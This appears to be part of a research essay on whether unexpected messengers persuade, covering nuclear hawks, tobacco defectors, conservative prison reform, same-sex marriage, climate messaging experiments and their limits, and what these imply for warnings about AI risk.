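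Suppose the country spends 15% and its rival 10%, and a treaty would cut these to 10% and 5%. A dove with *g* = 0.4 values the present situation at 1.09. He values signing at 1.10 if the rival cheats by staying at 10%, so he would sign even if he expected cheating. A hawk with *g* = 0.9 values the present situation at 1.39. He values the treaty at 1.50 if the rival complies and 1.35 if it cheats, so he would sign only if he trusted the rival. Less informed senators can therefore learn something about the rival only from the hawk's signature, as in Cukierman and Tommasi's account of Nixon and China.

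A dove can get around this by finding a well-informed hawk in the Senate to vouch for the treaty, but the hawk can demand something in return. The "ratification premium" is this extra concession that doves have to make. Thirty years before New START, the hawk making demands was Sam Nunn. He pressed Carter for a bigger defence budget while the Senate was considering an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and Carter had largely given in by the time the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan sank the treaty.

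In the model, a hawk's endorsement of a treaty is informative even if it was given in exchange for something, provided that everyone can see what the hawk received. A hawk who knew that the treaty was unsafe would have demanded more. This offers some reassurance to anyone who recruits unexpected messengers, though few campaigns publish what they offer.

The model fits the four treaties well, but simpler explanations would too. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a hawk's sincere doubts from a Republican's wish to deny a Democrat a victory. Relations with Russia had also worsened between the two later treaties.

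An experiment can remove those complications. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test whether hawks find it easier to make peace. Their earlier summary for general readers (Mattes and Weeks 2018) describes a survey of a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Everyone read about a fictional President Richards, who in 2027 faces a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied his party and whether he had a reputation as a hawk or a dove. He then either withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, or left things as they were.

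Ordering the withdrawal raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points, but of the hawk by only 12. When respondents then learned that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove still lost support. When they learned instead that China had taken advantage of the gesture, both leaders lost support, the dove more than the hawk.

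This is good evidence that people judge the same act differently when a hawk does it, and the effect is large. Respondents were more confident that the hawk's gesture served the national interest, as attribution theory would predict. They also came to see him as a moderate, so they might have approved of him because they liked him more, not because they had learned anything about China. The survey also measured approval of a sitting president's performance, whereas a retired general who says that nuclear weapons are too dangerous to keep is asking people to believe a claim, which may be harder.

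### How much the hawks changed

The biggest reductions came too early for the four statesmen to have caused them. Foreign Policy In Focus put the world's stock of nuclear weapons at about 60,000 in 1990 and 35,000 roughly a decade later. Butler helped shrink the American arsenal and its target list while still in command, before he became an abolitionist. The end of the Cold War made those cuts possible, and by his own account it also made him think abolition was possible.

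Obama did not need much persuading either. As a student in 1983 he had written sympathetically about campaigners against the arms race. The four probably helped him most by making it harder for opponents to dismiss his goal as naive. The Republican former secretaries of state may have won a few votes for New START, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the $85 billion offered to the same senators at the same time.

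There is little sign that any of this reached the public. Just before the vote on New START, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it, according to a Pew survey that Kreps and colleagues cite. The hawks mostly influenced other officials and people who already followed nuclear policy.

### Speaking out in retirement

All of these men spoke after leaving office. Butler had been retired from the military for more than two years, Nitze was 92, and Kissinger had left the State Department thirty years earlier. A cynic might say that they waited until they could speak honestly without risking a command or a cabinet post.

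The usual reply is that they were risking their reputations. Butler told the Press Club that he had never imagined this role and did not relish it, and he asked the thousands who had served under him not to take his views as a slight on their service. This was a real sacrifice for a man who had spent 33 years in the Air Force. But he also gained attention and new admirers, and his speech was weaker evidence of his sincerity than a resignation in protest would have been.

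Retirement also helps, because a serving general has to defend official policy whatever he thinks of it. Listeners have less reason to suspect a retired general of saying what his employer wants, although they may wonder why he did not object earlier. *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* partly answers that question for Butler, describing a gradual change of mind and secrecy so strict that few people ever saw the whole nuclear war plan.

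### How far the precedent applies to AI

The nuclear hawks had first-hand knowledge of their subject. Butler had planned for the nuclear war he warned about, and McNamara had advised a president during the Cuban missile crisis. In AI, the people with comparable knowledge are the researchers and executives who build the systems, and they are already the usual messengers. A retired admiral is a more surprising messenger, but has no such experience with superintelligence. Kissinger, who later warned about AI as well, had worked on nuclear strategy for decades before he called for rethinking it.

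The nuclear danger was also easier to prove than the danger from AI. Nuclear bombs had destroyed two cities, and accidents kept happening. In August 2007, as Shultz and colleagues recount, an American bomber crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and for 36 hours nobody noticed they were missing. The hawks' audience already believed that the weapons could kill millions, so the hawks only had to persuade them that keeping the weapons was riskier than giving them up. Someone who warns that people could lose control of AI has to persuade many listeners that such a catastrophe is possible.

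The politics are more alike, because a treaty to limit AI would raise the same fear that a rival, this time China, would sign and then cheat. If the model of Kreps and colleagues is right, senators would learn little from a safety campaigner's support for such a treaty, and more from the support of a well-informed China hawk who had examined how it would be verified and was willing to vote for it.

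## Unlikely allies on tobacco, prisons and marriage, 1995 to 2018

The generals and statesmen who turned against nuclear weapons had little influence outside a small circle of officials. Three other American campaigns that had unexpected allies got much more of what they wanted. Between 1995 and 2018, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 25% to 14%, most Republican senators voted to shorten some prison sentences, and same-sex couples won the right to marry. The unlikely allies' contribution to these changes is much harder to determine.

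### The lobbyist and the heir

Victor Crawford was a Maryland politician who became a lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' trade association. LittleSis' *Victor L Crawford* dates his work there to 1986–1991. He had smoked since he was 13, and learned in 1991 that he had cancer. By 1993 it had spread to his lungs, liver and pelvis, and the next year he told a journalist how the industry lobbied.

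American Journalism Review recounted that the press found Crawford irresistible. The television programme 60 Minutes interviewed him, and President Bill Clinton, who was trying to restrict the marketing of cigarettes to children, had him as a guest on his Saturday radio broadcast. When reporters asked about his own responsibility, Crawford said he had known that cigarettes killed people and "did it for the money". He died in March 1996.

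Crawford gave up less by speaking against the industry than it appears, because it had already paid him and he had no career left to protect. His illness probably did more for his credibility, because a dying man has few reasons to lie. A suspicious listener could still attribute his change of heart to guilt. SourceWatch's *Victor Crawford* quotes him saying he was trying to "undo some of the damage" he had done.

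The surgeon general had told Americans in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and a lobbyist could add nothing to the medical evidence. He was most useful when he described from experience how the industry fought anti-smoking laws, and admitted that he, at least, had known what he was defending.

Patrick Reynolds, a grandson of the founder of the R. J. Reynolds tobacco company, had a famous name but less inside knowledge. In 1986 he asked Congress to ban all tobacco advertising, according to *Patrick Reynolds’ Bio* on his own website. A news item from that June, reproduced in *Newsclips 1986*, reported that he had sold his tobacco shares and that relatives disagreed with him. Selling shares is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the seller is paid for them, but falling out with family is a real loss.

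Congress never passed the complete ban, but Reynolds kept campaigning. In 2014 he spoke to pupils at two schools in Tennessee, and the Elizabethton Star's *RJ Reynolds’ grandson tells kids to say no to cigarettes* (2014) said many people might consider him an "unlikely source". He had been giving the same warning for 28 years by then, but the pupils had presumably never heard it from him.

The best chance to measure the effect of such people came in Massachusetts, which began a large anti-smoking campaign in 1993 and put former industry insiders in some of its television ads. A National Academies report cites an estimate that the campaign produced a relative change of 6% after adjusting for the price of cigarettes, which matters because the state had also raised its cigarette tax. But the estimate covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't isolate the insiders' effect.

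Massachusetts adults also tended to rate sad or frightening advertisements as more effective than funny ones, so a film of a man dying of cancer would probably have been rated highly whoever he had worked for.

Campaigners could also attack the industry without defectors. The National Cancer Institute (2020) describes how a national foundation adopted Florida's "truth" campaign, which relied on rebellious teenagers. Smoking had been falling since the 1960s, when more than 40% of adults smoked. Higher taxes, indoor smoking bans and the publication of the companies' own documents helped to keep it falling. Crawford and Reynolds may have sped this up a little, but nobody has shown that they did.

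### Conservatives who wanted fewer prisoners

In early 2007, official forecasts suggested that Texas would need about 17,000 more prison beds within five years. Jerry Madden, the Republican who chaired the corrections committee in the state House, worked with a Democratic senator, John Whitmire, on an alternative. The legislature put about $241 million into drug treatment and other programmes to keep people out of prison or get them out sooner.

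The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, took the idea to the rest of the country. In December 2010 it launched Right on Crime, a statement of principles whose signatories included Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, and Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's former attorney general. Right on Crime argued that conservatives should oppose wasteful spending in prisons as firmly as they did elsewhere in government.

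David Dagan and Steven Teles told this story in their book *Prison Break*, and Washington Monthly's review, *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016), summarises their explanation. Over twenty years, Christian conservatives, libertarian think tanks, senior Republicans and funders built relationships with one another. Trusted members of the group then vouched that someone could support cutting prison numbers and still be a conservative. Dagan and Teles, borrowing from the Yale professor Dan Kahan, call this *identity vouching*.

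The reformers drew on conservative ideas to criticize prisons instead of repeating liberal arguments. Dagan and Teles call this an "indigenous" language, as Reason explained in its review. A Republican could oppose mass imprisonment because he distrusted government bureaucracies or believed that sinners could be redeemed. This makes the case less useful as evidence about messengers, because both the speaker and the words changed. A liberal who made the same argument about government waste might have persuaded some Republicans too.

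Vouching can also change how people vote without changing what they believe. A Republican who privately thought prison sentences were too long might have kept quiet for fear of being called soft on crime. That accusation was harder to make once Meese had signed.

The main rival explanation is that crime fell and prisons cost too much. The rate of violent crime in the United States nearly halved between 1991 and 2010, so politicians had less to fear from voters. The recession that began in late 2007 then squeezed state budgets. New York and California didn't need the example of Texan conservatives to reduce their prison populations. New York's had been shrinking since about 2000, long before Right on Crime existed, and California cut its own after the Supreme Court ordered it to in 2011.

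Texas had a large surplus in 2007 and could have afforded the prisons, so money does not fully explain Texas's decision, even if its leaders disliked the price. Falling crime seems to have given politicians in both parties an opportunity for reform, and people like Madden and Meese helped Republicans take it.

The alliance also lasted longer than some observers expected. In July 2016, Frum discussed with Teles how Donald Trump's rise might end it (Frum, 2016, *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime*). Trump instead signed the First Step Act in December 2018, which shortened some federal drug sentences and let many prisoners earn earlier release. The Senate had passed it by 87 votes to 12, with 38 Republicans in favour and 12 against. The law was modest, since federal prisons held only about one American prisoner in eight, but few Republicans would have voted for it in the 1990s.

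### Republicans for same-sex marriage

In May 2009, two lawyers who had opposed each other in Bush v. Gore, the case that settled the 2000 presidential election, sued together to overturn California's ban on same-sex marriage. David Boies had represented Al Gore. Theodore Olson, the more surprising of the two, had represented George W. Bush and then served as his solicitor general, arguing the government's cases before the Supreme Court. Olson told conservatives that they ought to welcome more couples into an institution they valued. Several gay-rights groups had reservations about the case because they thought it was premature and might set their cause back.

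Ken Mehlman, who had managed Bush's 2004 campaign and chaired the Republican National Committee, announced in 2010 that he was gay and raised money for the lawsuit against California's ban on same-sex marriage. In early 2013 he helped organise a brief in which 131 Republicans asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban. One of them, Meg Whitman, had supported the ban when she ran for governor of California in 2010. Weeks later Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, announced that he now supported same-sex marriage, two years after his son came out to him. In 1996 he had voted to deny such marriages federal recognition.

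Most of these people were trying to reach other Republicans and the justices. Listeners who considered motives would have learned little from Mehlman or Portman, since Mehlman stood to gain the right to marry and Portman loved his gay son. Olson had no obvious personal motive, so he is a better example of a counter-stereotypical messenger, although lawyers are hired to argue their clients' side.

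Olson and Boies won at trial. In June 2013 the Supreme Court let that victory stand on procedural grounds, so same-sex couples could marry in California again, but it did not rule on the arguments in the Republicans' brief. Other lawyers brought the case that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Anthony Kennedy, the Reagan appointee who wrote that decision, needed little persuading from Olson, because he had been writing opinions in favour of gay rights since 1996.

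Public support for same-sex marriage also rose, from 40% in 2009 to 67% in 2018 in Gallup's polls, although most Republicans were still opposed. The political scientists Brian Harrison and Melissa Michelson, writing for Oxford University Press, attribute the rise partly to younger people replacing older ones and partly to people seeing more of gay men and lesbians in the media and in their own lives. Legalisation itself may have helped. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) compared surveys from before and after the law changed, and concluded that a new policy tends to increase approval of the group it benefits, or at least to reduce opposition.

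### A footballer in Wisconsin

Harrison and Michelson think that hearing from members of one's own group mattered too, and tested this in 14 randomised experiments between 2011 and 2014. In Appleton, Wisconsin, they showed passers-by a statement in favour of same-sex marriage from either LeRoy Butler, a former Green Bay Packers football star, or the rapper Jay-Z. Packers fans who read Butler's statement became much more supportive than fans who read Jay-Z's. The choice of statement made no difference among people who were not fans.

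In a later article for Good Authority, a political science website, Harrison and Michelson reported that among people who heard about Butler, support was 77.8% for Packers fans and 63.2% for non-fans. This comparison is less informative than the one between Butler and Jay-Z, because the experimenters could not randomly assign who would be a fan, and fans may differ from other people in Appleton in many ways.

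Skidmore College's *Gender attitude changers* (2017) calls the idea behind the experiments "dissonant identity priming". The speaker reminds listeners of an identity they share with him, then says something they did not expect from someone with that identity. This combines surprise with group membership, and the Packers result suggests that membership mattered more. A retired footballer who supports same-sex marriage should also surprise people who don't follow the team, but he moved them no more than Jay-Z did, although some of them may not have known who he was.

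Harrison and Michelson report that the method worked "most of the time", including with religious, ethnic and party identities. In *God and Marriage*, religious respondents were more likely to express support for same-sex marriage after reading a statement from a religious source than from an anonymous one. But a clergyman's approval may have made some of them feel freer to admit a view they already held. Distinguishing this from persuasion would require asking the same people again weeks later.

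### The canvassing study that fell apart

In December 2014 the journal Science published an experiment that seemed to have done that. Michael LaCour, a doctoral student in Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia University, reported that 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers had talked with voters for about 20 minutes about same-sex marriage or recycling. Halfway through the conversations about marriage, the gay canvassers said they would like to marry but the law would not let them. The straight canvassers said the same about a friend or relative.

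Straight and gay canvassers both supposedly made voters much more favourable within days. Nine months later, the straight canvassers' effect had disappeared, while the gay canvassers' effect had grown and spread to other people in the same homes. This would have counted against the theory that surprise persuades, since gay people who want to marry are among the most predictable advocates of same-sex marriage.

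David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) describes how they launched a pilot on 6 May 2015 and found that far fewer people answered their survey than LaCour had reported. On 15 May they contacted the firm they believed had carried out LaCour's survey. The firm said it knew nothing about the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and could not have done much of what the article described.

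They went back to LaCour's data, which recorded how warmly people felt towards gay men and lesbians on a scale from 0 to 100. The first round of answers, supposedly from Los Angeles County, was statistically indistinguishable from a 2012 national survey that LaCour had access to. Real respondents tend to be inconsistent from one survey to the next, and many of them choose 50. In LaCour's later rounds the cluster at 50 had gone, and everyone's answers had moved by small amounts that followed a perfect bell curve. Broockman and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the national survey would produce almost the same patterns.

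Green asked for a retraction on 19 May, and Science retracted the article nine days later. McNutt (2015) wrote in *Editorial retraction* that the journal acted because LaCour's lawyer had confirmed that respondents never received the payments the article described and that the article's funding statement was untrue, and because LaCour had not produced the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. According to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, he denied the accusations and said that the data had been destroyed. Green called his own failure to check the original data "a serious mistake" in a statement reprinted in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025).

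Broockman and Kalla still finished their own experiment, on prejudice against transgender people in Miami. They randomly assigned 1,825 registered voters to a conversation on that subject or on recycling, and 501 came to the door (Broockman and Kalla, 2016). The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, then to consider whether transgender people might feel the same way. The conversations lasted about ten minutes.

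Voters who had this conversation felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on the same kind of 100-point scale, and some of the effect remained three months later. They were also more supportive of a law against discrimination, but only after the survey defined "transgender". Fifteen of the canvassers were transgender and 41 were not, and both groups were effective. Interviewed in *Fighting Transphobia in 10 Minutes* (Chipman, 2016), Broockman guessed that the canvasser's identity made at most a small difference. He added that a similar study on abortion had found no effect.

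An experiment with 501 voters could easily miss a modest difference between the two kinds of canvasser. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reported three experiments with 6,869 voters in total, and again found no significant difference between canvassers who belonged to the group under discussion and those who did not. How the canvassers talked mattered more. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on voters' views on unauthorised immigrants, but when canvassers also swapped personal stories with voters and listened without judging, those views shifted for at least four months. The effects were small, between 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations across the three experiments.

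None of these experiments directly tested unexpected messengers. In Miami all the canvassers introduced themselves as volunteers from a gay-rights organisation, so voters could guess which side they were on. The experiments show that predictable advocates can change some minds if they go about it well. It is still unknown whether a Baptist pastor with the same script would have changed more.

### What the three campaigns had in common

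In each case the country was already moving in the direction the allies wanted. Smoking and crime were falling. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coauthor Retracts Study on Changing Same-Sex Marriage Opinions through Direct Contact* quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who pointed out that opinion on marriage was changing fast anyway. People who join a cause while it is winning tend to get too much credit for the victory. They may also find it easier to speak up then, in which case their support is partly a result of the change.

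The more effective allies also gave their audiences a particular reason to listen to them. Crawford knew how tobacco lobbyists worked, Meese had the standing to tell Republicans which views on prisons were acceptable for a conservative, and Butler was a hero to Packers fans. There is little sign that any of them had special influence with other audiences. A campaign that recruits a celebrated conservative should therefore expect him to help persuade conservatives, and perhaps only those who already like him.

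It also helped that listeners could change their minds about one issue without giving up much else. A smoker could turn his anger on the cigarette companies, and a Republican could support shorter prison sentences because he wanted smaller government. Olson similarly presented marriage as something conservatives already believed in.

The allies also had organisations behind them. Massachusetts paid for its advertisements with a cigarette tax, donors financed Olson and Boies's lawsuit, and the conservative prison reformers had spent two decades getting to know one another. Right on Crime began more than three years after the Texas reforms, so its signatories could point to a Republican state that had already tried the policy.

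## Republicans and officers as climate messengers, 2007 to 2021

In a report published in April 2007, eleven retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that drought, floods and migration would make unstable countries more likely to collapse or go to war. CNA, a research organisation best known for its work for the US Navy, had brought them together. Their chairman, the former Army chief of staff Gordon Sullivan, warned against waiting for complete certainty, because things go badly for commanders who do that on a battlefield.

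Other officers took up the argument. *A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) quotes the retired Marine general John Allen using the same phrase in 2019. By then the military had evidence from one of its own bases. That March, floodwater partly submerged the only runway at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, home of the Strategic Command that Lee Butler once led.

Republicans who wanted action on climate change became unexpected messengers as the partisan divide on the subject widened. Brown (2020), in *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief*, recalls that George H. W. Bush spoke about the risks of global warming when he ran for president in 1988. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in belief in climate change grew from 17 percentage points in 2000 to 61 points by 2019.

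Researchers published the main experiments on these messengers more than a decade after the generals' report. In several, they changed the text as well as the speaker, and in most, they questioned people only once, right after the reading.

### A Republican who corrects a Republican

The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs described two online experiments in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, in 2018. In the main experiment, 1,338 people read a news story in which the Republican senator James Inhofe denied that humans were warming the planet. The story ended there for some readers. Others read a longer version that summarised the scientific consensus and quoted a NASA climatologist, a Democratic senator or a Republican congressman saying, in identical words, that it was time to "defer to the experts".

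The Republican was more persuasive than the Democrat in almost every comparison. Republicans and independents responded to him most, and he outdid the scientist by as much as 15% on whether climate change is a serious problem. Democrats also agreed more with climate science when a Republican defended it than when a Democrat did. Unlike the senator in Berinsky's "death panels" experiment, this Republican asked people to take a threat seriously, which makes him a closer precedent for a warning about AI.

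The sample included few Republicans, only a fifth of the participants, or roughly 65 for each version of the story. By chance, 47% of the people who read the Republican's correction were Democrats, compared with 36% of those who read the Democrat's. This would make the Republican seem more effective in any average across the whole sample, though not in comparisons within one party. The set-up may also have helped the Republican. Inhofe had just denied the science, so a Democrat who contradicted him could seem to be scoring a political point, while a Republican was breaking with his party. A Republican who raises the alarm unprompted might be less effective.

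The pilot experiment, with about 970 people, used real quotations that differed between speakers. Republicans who read only the denial scored 6.4 out of 10 on whether the climate is changing. Those who also read a Republican's correction scored 7.6, and those who also read about a scientific report scored 7.2, but the difference between 7.6 and 7.2 could easily be chance. Democrats who read a Republican's correction were no more convinced of human causes (8.0) than those who read a Democrat's (7.9), and both groups were slightly less convinced than Democrats who read no correction (8.4).

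### Four sources and two threats

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, recruited 1,850 people in July 2018 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay. Everyone read a short appeal for cleaner energy. One version said climate change threatened national security because it could cause migration and wars over land and water. The other said it threatened the environment through coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. Each appeal was attributed to military leaders, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders, climate scientists or "some groups".

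Within each theme, only the source changed, so this design isolates the messenger effect better than most. The table shows how Republicans' responses to each source differed from those of Republicans who read the same appeal attributed to "some groups".

| Source | Security appeal: threat to national security (1–5) | Security appeal: support for clean-energy laws (1–7) | Environmental appeal: threat to the environment (1–5) | Environmental appeal: support for clean-energy laws (1–7) |
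|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military leaders | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| Republican leaders | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.50 | +0.51 |
| Democratic leaders | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.07 |
| Climate scientists | +0.12 | −0.22 | +0.05 | +0.11 |

Military leaders seem to have persuaded Republicans that climate change threatens national security, while Republican leaders seem to have persuaded them that it threatens the environment. Writing for general readers in The Conversation, the researchers called military leaders the most influential source for Republicans.

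That is more confident than the data allow. Bolsen and colleagues asked seven questions about each of the eight appeals with a named source, which makes 56 comparisons for Republicans alone, with about 55 Republicans in each group. They called a result significant if chance would produce one that large in that direction less than 10% of the time. Because a result can go in either direction, about 11 of the 56 would count as significant even if the source made no difference. They found 14 significant results among Republicans and 10 among Democrats.

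Two of the Republican results clearly pass the usual, stricter test: the effect of military leaders on the perceived threat to national security, and the finding that Republicans were much less likely to think politics drives climate research after Republican leaders made the security appeal. But chance alone would produce two or three such results in 56 attempts. The experiment is suggestive, and researchers should repeat it with many more Republicans.

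Across the whole sample, people who read the security appeal attributed to climate scientists were less sure that the climate was changing, and less supportive of clean-energy laws, than people who read it attributed to "some groups". Attributing the environmental appeal to scientists did not make it more persuasive either, even though it was about their own field.

### A soldier against a scientist

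Motta and colleagues tested whether ordinary soldiers could persuade conservatives, since readers may suspect a retired general of political ambitions. In May 2019 they showed each of 1,702 American adults either one of four invented opinion articles or, for comparison, a short history of baseball. The writer was either a soldier with ten years in the Army, writing in Military Times, or a climate scientist writing in Scientific American. Each had one article about the environment and one about national security.

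The main result concerns people who described themselves as very conservative. According to the researchers' statistical model, 16% of those who read about baseball thought humans were causing climate change, compared with 38% of those who read the soldier's article on national security. This difference combines the effects of the soldier, the subject of security and reading about climate change at all. The messenger effect is the difference between the soldier and the scientist on the same subject, which can be calculated from the coefficients that Motta and colleagues published.

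| What very conservative people read | Thought humans cause climate change | Thought it very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| History of baseball | 16% | 20% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist on national security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on national security | 38% | 31% |

The soldier's article on national security outperformed the scientist's by one point on the cause of climate change and by four on its danger. His article on the environment did slightly worse than the scientist's. All of these gaps are well within the margin of error. Only the soldier's security article had a statistically significant effect compared with the baseball story, but the scientist's security article came so close to significance that this is no reason to think the soldier was more persuasive. The experiment gives some evidence that articles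 about climate change can persuade very conservative people, and almost none that it matters whether a soldier wrote them.

None of the articles increased conservatives' support for climate policies such as limits on power plant emissions. Motta and colleagues suggest this might be because the articles did not recommend any policy.

### What a speaker could plausibly say

Brown also mentions the condition that the message be something the speaker would plausibly say. This comes from a 2019 study by Ahn, Paek and Tinkham on advertisements that discourage students from binge drinking, so applying it to climate requires separate support.

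In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, military leaders changed Republicans' view of the security threat only when they talked about security. When they talked about the environment, Republicans became slightly more inclined to call climate change a hoax, though that result is weak. Climate scientists did worst when they talked about security. Bolsen and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment in which a warning about national security angered people who doubted climate change. The researchers who ran it wondered whether the cause was a mismatch between the messenger and the message.

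This condition is compatible with the idea that surprise persuades, because a speaker can reach a surprising conclusion for reasons that are typical of him. Conservatives may not expect a general to worry about climate change, but they would expect him to worry about flooded bases. If he talked about coral reefs instead, they might suspect that an environmental group had written his speech. According to attribution theory, that suspicion is enough to stop them from concluding that the facts persuaded him. An admiral who warns about AI would be wise to start with something like cyberattacks or nuclear command.

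Motta and colleagues cite a January 2019 survey in which more than three-quarters of American service members expected climate change to damage military bases, and nearly two-thirds expected it to cause conflict over food and water.

Being plausible did not help the soldier in Brown's own experiment, an undergraduate thesis at Mississippi State University. Brown screened about 7,000 people online, and 414 who denied that humans were changing the climate took part. Some read nothing, and the rest read a short message about immigration, national security or climate science. Each message came from either a professor of the subject or someone with practical experience (a border patrol agent, a soldier or a high school science teacher).

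On average, people who read the three practical speakers believed more strongly that the climate is changing, and were more concerned about it, than people who read the professors. But the soldier was the weakest of the three. His readers scored 6.2 out of 10 for belief that the climate is changing, while people who had read nothing scored 6.3. He also did no better than the professor of national security at convincing readers that humans were responsible. Brown suspected that the security message was too complicated, since readers had to work out for themselves how a weaker military would affect them.

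The science teacher's readers were the most likely to think that the climate is changing, and they rated the teacher the most trustworthy and knowledgeable of the six speakers. This suggests that trust matters more than surprise, since few people would be surprised to hear about climate change from a science teacher. But the ranking may not hold up, because the groups had only about 60 people each and two-thirds of participants finished in under five minutes.

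### A month of videos

In all of these experiments, people read a text because someone had asked or paid them to. Matthew Goldberg, of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, and three colleagues tried to reach people going about their ordinary business. They ran advertisements on Facebook, YouTube and other sites from 19 July to 20 August 2019, according to The Journalist's Resource, which explains research to reporters. The advertisements appeared in randomly chosen zip codes in two closely contested congressional districts, one near St Louis and one near Atlanta.

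The videos featured the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys, the former Republican congressman Bob Inglis, and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a think tank. Each spoke from their own perspective. Keys, for example, said that rising seas were affecting at least 19 military bases. According to Grist, advertising software targeted the videos at conservatives with moderate views on climate change, who Goldberg said are easier to persuade.

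Afterwards the researchers surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in the zip codes that had received the videos. In those zip codes, 40% of Republicans said global warming was real, compared with 33% of Republicans elsewhere. They were also more likely to say that humans were causing it (29% compared with 19%) and that it would harm future generations (41% compared with 25%). Only 540 of those surveyed were Republicans, so the first gap could be due to chance. The other two are less likely to be, although assigning the videos by zip code rather than by individual makes all the figures less certain.

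This is the best evidence that such a campaign can work outside a survey. It is weaker evidence about messengers, because no zip code received the same arguments from a Democrat or an environmentalist. Residents of the chosen zip codes also received an average of about seven videos each, and repetition might account for some of the change.

### How large the effect is, and how long it lasts

Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, combined 76 experiments on all kinds of climate messages, with 76,033 participants. The average message shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. On a question that divides people evenly, that would change the minds of about three people in a hundred. They found no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats or between types of message, but support for policies moved less than belief in climate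 change. They did not analyze unexpected messengers separately, so their results give a baseline for climate messages but don't show whether an admiral would do better.

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) got similar figures in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, which tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points. The effects varied little by party, although some theories predict that a message aimed at one group will work best on that group. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes.

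By these standards, a jump from 16% to 38% after one newspaper article is too large to be a believable estimate of what a soldier adds, and the comparison with the scientist suggests that the soldier added very little. A reasonable guess is that putting an unexpected name on a single text changes belief by between zero and a few percentage points. It might do more among conservatives who have not made up their minds. There is hardly any evidence that it changes support for laws. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, Republicans supported clean-energy laws more when Republican leaders made the environmental appeal, but the effect was weak and did not appear when those leaders made the security appeal.

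Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Goldberg and his colleagues did not follow up in the two districts, and Motta and colleagues warn that readers may forget an article within days. In Berinsky's experiment, the effect of the Republican's correction had mostly worn off after a week. A campaign that relies on unexpected messengers should probably repeat its message, though this would make the messengers somewhat less surprising.

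### Surprise or shared identity

As in Berinsky's experiment, the other party's response is the better test of whether surprise makes a messenger more believable. If Democrats believe a Republican more than they believe a Democrat, party loyalty cannot be the reason.

Benegal and Scruggs found this in their main experiment but not in their pilot, and Bolsen and colleagues did not find it. Most of the Democrats in Bolsen and colleagues' experiment already supported climate action so strongly that no speaker could have increased their support much. But they rated the national security threat at only 3.3 out of 5, which left room for an increase. Military leaders raised that rating by 0.28 with the security appeal and 0.57 with the environmental one. Republican leaders, who should have been at least as surprising, changed it by −0.15 and +0.21 respectively, and both changes could be due to chance.

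In the video trial, Democrats in the chosen zip codes were six points more likely to say that global warming was real and nine points more likely to blame humans. Those gains were almost as large as the Republicans', although the videos were meant for conservatives. Democrats may have been impressed to hear this from a Republican or a general, but they might have responded the same way to any well-made climate advertisement.

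The evidence that shared identity persuades people is a little stronger. Bolsen and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman in which Republicans were more likely to support a climate proposal when Republican leaders endorsed it. The endorsement seems to have worked partly by convincing them that other Republicans supported it too. This resembles the way conservative prison reformers vouched for reform as fellow conservatives, and it doesn't require people to reason about why the leaders took their position.

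In *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, Carpenter and Cruz (2026) examined how shared identity might persuade people. In the first of two studies, 651 Americans read the same argument for a 10% tax on meat, from an organisation that described itself as conservative, liberal or bipartisan. Carpenter and Cruz concluded that a source with the reader's politics is more persuasive partly because the reader feels at one with it. But people who had been keen to promote the tax two weeks earlier also tended to feel closer to the organisation afterwards, so some of that closeness may result from agreeing with the message.

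Neither explanation fits the generals well. Most Republicans have never served in the armed forces, and many Democrats trust officers too, so trust in the military alone may explain why both parties listened to the generals on national security.

On the whole, shared identity and trust explain these results better than surprise does, but the experiments were not designed to settle the question. Benegal and Scruggs, Bolsen and colleagues, Motta and colleagues, and Brown all varied the speaker without asking readers what they had expected that person to say. A better test would show Republicans the same warning from two Republican politicians, after telling them that one had campaigned on climate change for years and the other had always dismissed it. Only the second politician's warning would surprise readers, although both politicians would belong to their party.

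## Former security officials on AI, 2018 to 2026

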